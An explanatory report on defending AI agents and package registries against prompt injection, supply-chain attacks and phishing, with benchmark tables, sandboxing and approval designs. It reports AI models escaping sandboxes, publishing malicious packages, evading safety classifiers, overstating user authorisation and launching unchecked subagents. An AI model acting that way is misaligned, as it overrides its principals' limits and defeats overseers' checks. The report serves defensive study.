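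The institute designed one of the tests and Anthropic trained the model, so neither is a neutral judge. Both have arranged for an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers a different case, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI attack, so outsiders can already check part of the evidence.

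## Defences built into the model and the agent's permissions

Developers can use training and filters to make an agent's model harder to deceive, but these defences sometimes fail. Permissions, isolation and fixed rules limit what the agent can do even if its model is deceived, which reduces the damage but also hinders useful work.

### Training and filters

Developers train a model against prompt injection by giving it practice tasks in which a web page, email or tool result contains instructions planted there. They reward the model for finishing the user's task without following the planted instructions. The model becomes more likely to treat outside text as information rather than as commands, but this is a learned tendency that no software enforces.

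Filters add a check outside the model. They are usually classifiers, smaller models that sort text into categories such as harmless and suspicious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes two filters in Claude Code. "Probes" inspect each tool result before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attacker has to get past both.

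The probes check for injected instructions, so they may miss forged data, which contains none. The other classifier may miss a harmful action that fits the user's request, such as installing a package during project setup.

### Injection rates in system cards

A system card is a developer's report of a new model's test results. The Fable 5.1 card, from 1 September 2026, includes a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan with 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and control of a graphical interface. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that had worked on several models. The attacks are meant to make the agent do irreversible harm, such as sending out private data or making a payment. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded at least once within a given number of attempts.

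| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | | 9.2% |
| Most other companies' models | | | 24% to 53% |

The comparison between companies is rough because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their standard classifiers but without the probes, and apparently tested the other models through their public services, which may include extra protection. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it controlled a graphical interface, where the success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding.

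Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 in every injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison, so resistance to planted instructions doesn't protect against a malicious user. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

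Fable 5.1 did much worse in coding against Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to improve its attacks. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against the newer ones.

| Model (with thinking) | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
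|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate on the fixed collection of attacks but nearly the highest against Shade, where the less capable Sonnet 5 had the lowest. A buyer who compares models on only one of these tests could therefore pick the wrong one. The probes stopped nearly four-fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded on Fable 5.1, but an attacker with 200 tries could still succeed in 18 scenarios. Anthropic points out that the test favours the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk detection with every attempt.

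### Why a low rate may not be enough

If every attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then n attempts succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.1%, an attacker needs about 700 attempts for an even chance, and sending 700 emails costs almost nothing.

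Real attempts are not independent, however. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, when it controlled a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that by the 200th attempt at least one had succeeded 78.6% of the time. Eight independent attempts would have reached 79%. Attacks evidently succeeded at once in some scenarios and almost always failed in others. The Shade results show the same pattern. At a success rate of 9.26% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have broken practically every scenario, but nine of the 40 held.

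An average rate of 1% can therefore describe very different situations. If every agent gives way in 1% of attempts, an attacker with 100 tries at one agent has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If one agent in a hundred always gives way and the others never do, the attacker's chance against a randomly chosen agent stays at 1% however often they try. But an attacker who sends one email to each of 10,000 agents can expect about 100 of them to give way in both situations.

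Attempts also influence each other. The formula understates the risk if an attacker sees why one message failed and writes a better one, and overstates it if a defender notices the first attempts and blocks the rest.

### Can training solve the problem?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. The article contrasts this with OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view, because nothing inside a language model separates data from instructions.

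Optimists can point to fast progress on the Gray Swan benchmark, where the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder. If rates keep falling, attacks on ordinary users may become unprofitable, even if some remain possible. Companies already tolerate some risk from employees who sometimes fall for phishing.

However, even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all browser attacks, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. They are not a random sample, since real attackers choose whatever works. The benchmark figure for Opus 5 also rose to 4.8% in the September card, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The model had the same name in both reports, so the increase is probably due to a harder test.

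The right behaviour to train is also unclear, because users often want an agent to follow outside instructions. A model that ignores every planted instruction can still be misled by forged information.

The disagreement is partly about what "solved" means. Training may make successful injections rare enough for an agent that summarises news articles. But the sceptics have the better case for an agent that can make payments or publish software, because one successful attack may be enough to cause serious harm, and no test can prove that the next attack will fail.

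### CaMeL: separating reading from acting

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, is designed to work even if outside text manipulates a model. It divides the agent's work between two models and an ordinary program. Suppose Marta, the architect, asks her AI email assistant to send her price list to whoever wrote about a kitchen extension.

1. A planning model sees only Marta's request. It writes a short program: find the email, extract the sender's address, attach the price list, send.
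2. A reading model, which has no tools, reads the stranger's email and returns the address.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan and labels each piece of data with its origin and with who may receive it.
4. Before every action, that program compares the labels with written rules. Marta's price list may go to anyone, for example, but letters from her bank may go only to her.

The stranger's hidden order to forward the bank letter reaches only the reading model, which cannot send anything or add a step to the plan. The order could still make the reading model return a false address, and the price list would then go to the wrong person. The labels and rules are meant to limit such errors. In tests by Choi and colleagues, separating the models did not stop every attack with forged data, but adding strict rules did.

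With that protection, the agent completed fewer than half as many harmless tasks as it did without a defence. Many useful requests can't become a fixed plan, because the next step depends on what the agent reads. If Marta tells the assistant to do whatever Anna asks in her email, the planning model cannot set out the steps in advance. Following an installation guide raises the same problem. Somebody also has to write the rules, and a rule that is too loose lets an attack through.

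CaMeL doesn't check whether information is true. A stranger's email can still put a false statement into a summary, and if Marta asks the agent to buy something from a scam website, the purchase is part of the legitimate plan.

### Isolated environments

Coding agents need more freedom than a fixed plan allows. Vyskočil and colleagues want them to work for long periods without supervision, so they run each agent in a container, an environment separated from the rest of the computer. They treat the model and everything the agent reads and writes as untrusted. A poisoned package that runs in the container can damage the project there but can't search the developer's other files.

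A list of forbidden commands is a weak defence. Vyskočil and colleagues cite reports of agents that got around a ban on the version-control program git by calling its functions from a Python script. An agent can do this without malicious intent, because the ban keeps it from reaching its goal.

Limits on outbound connections make data theft harder. Allowing only approved addresses keeps the agent more useful than the complete cut-off that Zhu, Huang and colleagues tested, but it is less secure because an attacker can send data through an approved service. If the agent may write to GitHub, for example, stolen data can leave through a public repository, as it did in the Nx attack.

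Isolation also doesn't protect against what leaves the container on purpose. The developer will eventually run the agent's code elsewhere, including any malicious code in it. Chu describes how a document from one web search can also corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. Deleting the container after each task won't prevent this if the harness keeps the agent's memory.

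The barrier can also be flawed. A configuration error left internet access open in the test where Mythos 5 published its malicious package. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then reached Hugging Face's live systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to access, which Anthropic rated low severity.

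Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company found minimal real-world impact. A short link can get past a harness that checks only the requested address, so the harness should also check the final destination.

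Developers can train models to respect barriers such as sandboxes. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 tried to escape from sandboxes less often in controlled tests. That lowers the risk from the model but doesn't fix flaws in the sandbox, which malicious code from a package may also exploit.

### Credentials the model never sees

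A model can't reveal a credential it never receives. Vyskočil and colleagues recommend keeping credentials away from the agent. To do this, the developer can give the credential to a small program outside the agent's container. The agent sends its request without the credential, and the program adds the credential and forwards the request.

This would have stopped the agent in Varonis' test from emailing cloud keys to the fake team lead, provided nobody had left copies in the mailbox. It would not stop an agent from misusing its access. If the outside program adds a publishing key to every request, an attacker who controls the agent can publish a poisoned package without learning the key. The program therefore also has to restrict which requests it accepts, for instance by allowing the agent to download packages but not publish them.

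Credentials that expire quickly limit how long an attacker can use them after stealing them. Most of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked a day later. If they had expired after an hour, they would have been much less useful to the attackers. But a one-hour limit would not stop a worm that uses each token as soon as it steals it.

The agent loses little ability under these arrangements, since it can still do everything its task requires. Most of the burden falls on the people who set them up. They have to work out which access each task needs, and long tasks may fail when a credential expires halfway through.

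### Fixed rules on recipients

Marta could also let her assistant send mail only to addresses in her contacts or ones she has typed herself. The harness enforces the rule, so the stranger's email can't override it, however persuasive it is. The assistant can't send her bank letter to an unknown address, but it also can't answer a new client until she adds the client's address.

Such a rule misses attacks that stay among permitted recipients, like the invoice fraud of October 2026. Rules about single actions also miss harm that comes from combining permitted ones, which Chu considers typical of attacks on agents. For example, an assistant allowed to copy a letter into a shared folder and to invite a client to that folder could give the client the letter by doing both.

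Rules can cover more than recipients. In tests by Choi and colleagues, Progent's written rules more than halved the success rate of attacks that used forged data, with little loss of performance on harmless tasks. The automatic check before package installation applies the same idea to a developer's computer.

### Approval by people and by other models

Many harnesses require the user's approval before a risky action. This works only if the approval request shows the details that matter, such as the recipient, the registry or the actual change to the code. The harness should take these details from its own records rather than the model's description, because a forgery may have misled the model, as in the attack on code review.

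Vyskočil and colleagues consider step-by-step approval effective if the user checks every command, but they expect most developers to choose "allow all" sooner or later, though they didn't measure this. To find out how often people approve without reading, researchers would have to insert harmful requests, as Lain and colleagues did with simulated phishing emails. Counting approvals wouldn't be enough, because almost all requests are harmless and users should approve them.

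Attention is hard to maintain because attacks are rare. If a developer answers 50 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, the developer will see a malicious one about every 200 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

A second model can review an agent's actions without getting tired. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses the probes and the classifier for dangerous tool calls, is now its default permission setting, according to Anthropic. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, review by a second model prevented most of the harmful effects but also blocked some useful work. SUPERVISOR, the defence for web agents, makes a similar check before each click. Vyskočil and colleagues object that an attacker who can trick one agent may also be able to trick two. The reviewer is safer if it sees only the user's request and the proposed action, because the attacker's text then has fewer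 ways to reach it, but it also has less information about the agent's reasons for the action.

An agent may get around an approval system. In its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started subordinate agents with permission checks switched off. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task. They made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, but that could still mean dozens in a million. The harness should therefore apply the checks to subordinate agents as well and stop when a check breaks down.

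### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. It also recommends that organisations consider whether a simpler solution would work.

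One of its hypothetical cases shows why. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it wide access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity with the fewest privileges its task requires. Credentials should expire when the job ends, and the agent should need new ones for each high-impact action. They also want organisations to isolate high-risk agents, prevent agents from changing the logs, and restrict tools to approved versions. The agencies regard filters for incoming text as only a partial remedy.

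The agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when human approval is needed. They would require it where a mistake could do serious harm, for example before the agent resets a system, sends data out of the network or deletes important records. Limiting approval to such actions would also reduce the number of requests and give people a better chance of reading them.

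The guidance contains dozens of measures but doesn't rank them or estimate how much each one helps, so a small company that can afford only a few has to choose for itself. The attacks on agents suggest restricting the agent's access first, because narrow permissions limit the harm from false requests, injected instructions and the agent's own misconduct.

Taken literally, the restriction to non-sensitive tasks would rule out many common uses. Marta's mailbox contains bank letters, and a package maintainer's laptop can be used to publish software to thousands of people. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their cyber security, but warned that agents' autonomy and privileges create opportunities for prompt injection and data compromise.

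## Defences in package registries, projects and organisations

A package registry can protect everyone who installs from it, including people whose agents run with approval prompts switched off, whereas limits on an agent protect only the people who set them. Defenders can stop a malicious package when the attacker logs in or publishes, when scanners examine the new version, when other people's tools download it, or when its code first runs.

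### Logging in as the maintainer

Many attacks on popular packages start with the theft of a maintainer's login. A one-time code from a phone offers limited protection, because an attacker can collect the code through a fake npm page and use it on the real site before it expires. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes such an attack, in which the victim's browser then opened the real npm sign-in page, making it seem that the first login had failed.

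Hardware security keys protect accounts from phishing through lookalike sites. The browser gives the key the address of the current site, and the key signs a reply that works only for that address, so a reply made for a lookalike site is useless at npm. Thomas and Moscicki of Google reported in *How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (2019) that codes sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. Nobody who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study.

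Such a key would probably have stopped the debug and chalk attack of September 2025, which began with one maintainer's phished credentials, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. It would have helped less against the axios attack, because the attackers controlled the maintainer's computer and could use sessions he had already logged in to.

### Publishing without a key to steal

Worms such as Shai-Hulud spread by finding publishing tokens on developers' machines. npm's Trusted Publishing, available since July 2025, makes those tokens unnecessary. The maintainer registers the GitHub repository and workflow file that are allowed to publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a credential that expires within minutes (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*).

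If Cline had used this method and revoked its old tokens, the attacker would have had no token to use in February 2026. But the method doesn't help if the attacker controls the whole npm account. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 that used stolen credentials. The attacker had only a publishing token in six of them and controlled the maintainer's account in the other six. Because the sample was limited to attacks with stolen credentials, it provides little evidence about attackers who hijack the publishing workflow itself.

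npm added a defence against hijacked workflows in May 2026. With staged publishing, a workflow uploads a new version to a queue, and a maintainer must approve it with a second factor before anyone can install it, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). This could have stopped the malicious Red Hat releases, because control of a GitHub account would not have been enough to approve them on npm. It depends on the maintainer noticing that a release is unexpected.

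Projects that still need tokens can now create ones that submit new versions only to the queue. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that these tokens can still move labels such as "latest", which determines the version users get by default. A thief could therefore point users to an old version with a known vulnerability. From January 2027, npm plans to block direct publishing with tokens that bypass two-factor authentication.

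### The Trusted Publishing flaw

In October 2026, the security company Bloom Security disclosed that strangers could have published new versions of more than 1,500 npm packages without stealing credentials. npm had identified each authorised repository by name. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm ignored that number until the repository first published a version, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

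If a maintainer set up Trusted Publishing, never used it, and later renamed or deleted the repository, an attacker could claim the old name, add a workflow file with the expected filename, and publish the package. Bloom tested the whole attack on its own package. The release carried a valid signed record of its build, which named the attacker's repository.

The exposed packages together had just over a million downloads a month, so most were small. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of them. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's. At that rate, people are unlikely to check by hand who owns each package's repository.

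Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new Trusted Publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes with it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub did not say whether it had also tied older configurations to permanent identities. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

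### Records of how a package was built

Provenance, the signed record of a package's build, can expose a version that an attacker uploaded from another computer. An attacker used stolen npm credentials to publish the poisoned axios versions, so an installer that required a provenance record from the project's own workflow could have rejected them.

A valid provenance record doesn't mean that the code is safe, as the Red Hat attack showed. The attacker never touched the protected main branch, according to Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports a later case in August, with ten malicious versions that all had valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports another compromised package in September.

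A stricter rule under which npm accepted builds only from the main branch would have worked against the Red Hat attack, because the attacker would also have had to get the altered workflow past that branch's protections.

### Scanning and removal

Automated scanners examine new packages for signs of malware, such as code that reads password files. In a 37-day trial, *One Detector Fits All* (2025) ran a scanner on 91,949 packages from PyPI. Each day, the scanner found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised two false alarms, which a small team can handle.

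The researchers set the scanner to flag about 0.1% of harmless packages. If it had flagged 10%, PyPI's staff would have faced roughly 250 false alarms a day. A large software company could accept the 10% setting because it monitored only 1,596 packages, which produced 1.24 false alarms a day.

Other scanners have found malware in live registries. *MalGuard* (2025) examined 64,348 PyPI packages and flagged 144, of which 113 were malicious. Most of the false alarms were test uploads that used suspicious functions without doing harm. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found 219 new malicious packages with its AI-based scanner, PyGuard, and PyPI's staff confirmed all of them. These field trials can't show how many malicious packages the scanners missed, because nobody has a complete list.

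Some malicious packages go undetected for years. *CHASE* (2026) cites one that stole Amazon cloud credentials. It stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads.

Removal can also be incomplete. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that malicious modules for the programming language Go remained available from a download proxy after their repositories disappeared from GitHub. PyGuard likewise found more than 4,500 malicious packages in mirrors, which are copies of a registry that other organisations run.

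### Waiting before installing a new version

Installers and update tools can ignore a new version of a package for its first few days, which gives others time to discover if it is malicious and get it removed. GitHub's Dependabot, which opens pull requests to update dependencies, has waited three days by default since July 2026, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

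Suppose 1,000 projects use a package, and each has a tool that checks for new versions once a day at a random time. An attacker publishes a malicious version, and the registry removes it three hours later. Three hours is an eighth of a day, so without a waiting period about 125 projects would pick it up. The table shows how this number changes if the version stays available longer.

| Time until removal | No wait | Three-day wait | Seven-day wait |
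|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 125 projects | 0 | 0 |
| 2 days | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 days | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 30 days | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 56.2% of configured Dependabot checks run daily and that other automated tools merge 8.17% of Dependabot's pull requests. At that rate, about ten of the 125 projects would merge the malicious version automatically. The others could still be at risk, because many projects install the new version to test each pull request.

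Past attacks on popular packages were mostly short. Datadog calculates that a 12-hour wait would have blocked both the axios and the Nx attacks. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that the malicious version was available for less than a week in eight of them. But well-known attacks are a biased sample, since attacks on obscure packages can go unnoticed for much longer.

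Delaying new versions can also delay security fixes. Dependabot exempts these fixes, but it can recognise one only after someone has published an advisory, a public notice of the vulnerability. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that for 83.1% of npm vulnerabilities the fix came out before the advisory, with a median lead of 19 days. Until the advisory appears, such a fix is delayed like any other new version.

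If a fix is released 19 days before the advisory, a project that waits seven days still gets it 12 days before the advisory. During that week, the danger comes from attackers who already know the flaw or work it out from the published fix. This risk seems acceptable for most projects, especially as the same study found that nearly a quarter of packages still rely on vulnerable or outdated versions. Without the exemption for security updates, the risk would be much higher, because a project could remain exposed for a week after the advisory made the flaw public.

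insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, objects that past attacks don't show what would happen if everyone waited, because fewer people would then install a malicious version early and notice it. Security companies' scanners would still find some attacks. The 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package on PyPI apparently all belonged to such companies. But it was users who first raised the alarm about axios, so universal waiting could well slow down some discoveries. Attackers could also write malware that stays inactive until the waiting period is over.

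Dependabot's wait doesn't apply when an agent runs an installation command itself, so the installer has to enforce the delay. Robert reports that pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has waited 24 hours by default since April 2026. npm has offered a delay since February, but it is off by default.

Few projects choose a delay on their own. Before Dependabot's default changed, only 135 of the 1,462 popular projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied had adopted one, usually seven days.

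### Blocking installation scripts

npm 12 blocks dependencies' installation scripts by default. A developer who needs one must approve it with a separate command, and npm records the approval in the project's settings. Socket reports that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation. The block would have stopped the malicious script in the axios attack, but not the code in the debug and chalk attack, which ran inside web applications and redirected cryptocurrency payments.

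A coding agent could also run the approval command, for instance if a malicious README lists it as a setup step, so the harness should require a person's consent for that command.

npm's change doesn't protect Python users. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found that 94.4% of the malicious PyPI packages it examined attacked during installation. Python's installer may run a package's own code when it builds the package from source. Developers can tell it to accept only ready-built packages, but then they can't install those that exist only as source code.

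### What the platforms changed in 2026

*Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) presents GitHub's measures as ways to disrupt different stages of an attack. The table also includes a change at PyPI described in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Rod Trent, 2026).

| Change | Automatic? |
|---|---|
| npm makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after a new email address or use of a recovery code | Yes |
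| npm 12 blocks dependencies' installation scripts | Yes |
| Dependabot waits three days | Yes |
| GitHub workflows that strangers can trigger may no longer write to the shared cache | Yes |
| PyPI rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old | Yes |
| npm holds new versions until a maintainer approves them | No |
| npm offers tokens that cannot publish directly | No |

The cache restriction blocks the route Khan described from Cline's issue workflow to its publishing credentials. PyPI's rule stops an attacker from adding a malicious file to an old release that users already trust.

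InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) points out that the strongest protections, trusted and staged publishing, remain optional. Some developers wanted npm to let authors sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions do. One of them had paid eight dollars for the expired email domain of a package's only author. He could then have reset the author's password and sent code to about 70,000 companies, and a 72-hour freeze would not have stopped him.

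Another developer replied that Linux distributions are safer mainly because fewer people can publish and releases take longer. Author signatures would have helped against the expired domain, but not against the axios attack if the signing key was on the maintainer's computer.

### Reviewing changes from strangers

Registry defences can't detect a bad change once a maintainer has accepted it. Projects therefore need to be careful with pull requests from unknown accounts, starting with the automated jobs those requests trigger. GitHub's standard step for copying code into a workflow now blocks strangers' code under commonly exploited triggers unless the project overrides it. Administrators can also restrict who may start a workflow.

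A contributor's reputation is a poor substitute for reading the code. Gooding notes in *UK Cyber Test* that an agent can now produce the contributor history and community feedback that maintainers use to judge a stranger. Mythos 5 submitted a pull request that hid malware behind a legitimate bug fix, and a GitHub user exposed the malware by running the code in an isolated container.

A project can require two maintainers to approve every change. An attacker then has to deceive or compromise two people, and endorsements from invented users don't count. This rule might have stopped the Anaconda patch, which went in after an apparent agent had worn down one maintainer with plausible replies. The rule is weaker if the attacker has become a maintainer, as in XZ Utils, because they can give one of the two approvals themselves. It also can't protect a package with a single maintainer, or one whose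 publishing workflow accepts code from an unprotected branch.

AI reviewers can read every pull request, but their reliability against malicious changes is much less clear than that of package scanners. Choi and colleagues showed that forged records could mislead three coding agents during review, but did not measure how often.

Even a fairly accurate AI reviewer would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 pull requests are malicious, and the reviewer catches nine of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. The maintainers would get about 209 warnings, only nine of them justified. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the rate used in the PyPI trial, they would get about 19. An AI reviewer is therefore more useful as an extra check than as one of the two required approvals, especially since an attacker can test a pull request on the same model beforehand.

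### Protecting employees and maintainers from deception

Organisations can give security keys to all employees, not just those who publish software. The keys make fake login pages much less useful to attackers, but they don't prevent an employee from approving a stranger's application on a genuine page, as in BluePhishing, or from installing malware during a fake meeting.

A check through a second channel suits such requests better. The employee contacts the supposed sender using a number or address from an earlier, trusted source, not the contact details in the message. The evidence for this advice comes mostly from individual cases such as the Arup fraud, which don't show how consistently employees would follow it under pressure.

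A campaign against maintainers of very popular packages targeted a Node.js maintainer who writes the blog Adventures in Nodeland. He recalls an unusually professional and urgent conversation, persistent follow-ups, and "review software" that came as a direct download link. With a rule never to install software for a meeting with a stranger, he would not have had to judge how genuine the people seemed.

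An agent's harness can make the second check compulsory, for example by blocking any change to a supplier's bank details until an employee confirms it by phone. Letting the agent decide whether to check is riskier, since the agents in *SEA* verified only a small share of the claims they could have checked.

Anti-phishing training has performed poorly in large trials. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) reports on ten simulated phishing campaigns sent to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Employees who received training after falling for an email had an average failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of untrained colleagues.

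The choice of bait mattered far more. A request to update an email password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a supposed change to the holiday policy fooled 30.8%. So a company that reports a falling click rate after training may just have sent test emails that were easier to spot.

In a 15-month experiment by Lain and colleagues, showing employees a training page after they fell for a simulated phishing email did not make them more resistant, and may have made them more susceptible. But employees kept reporting suspicious messages throughout, and the researchers found that a company could use these reports to detect new phishing campaigns. A single report can protect colleagues who would have clicked, provided the company acts on it before they open the message.
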